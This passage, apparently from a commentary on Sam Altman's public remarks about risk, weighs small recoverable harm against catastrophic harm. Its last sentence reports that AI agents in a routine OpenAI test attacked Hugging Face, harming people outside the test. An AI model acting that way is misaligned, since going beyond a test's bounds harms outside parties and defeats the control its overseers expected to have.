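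Altman had told Fortune three weeks earlier that "we will not put the world in harm's way", so it would be unfair to read the remark as accepting a risk of extinction. The two statements are compatible if he accepts small, recoverable harm but rules out harm that threatens everyone. But a company can't always tell in advance which kind it is risking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a routine test, and OpenAI had not expected them to harm anyone outside it.
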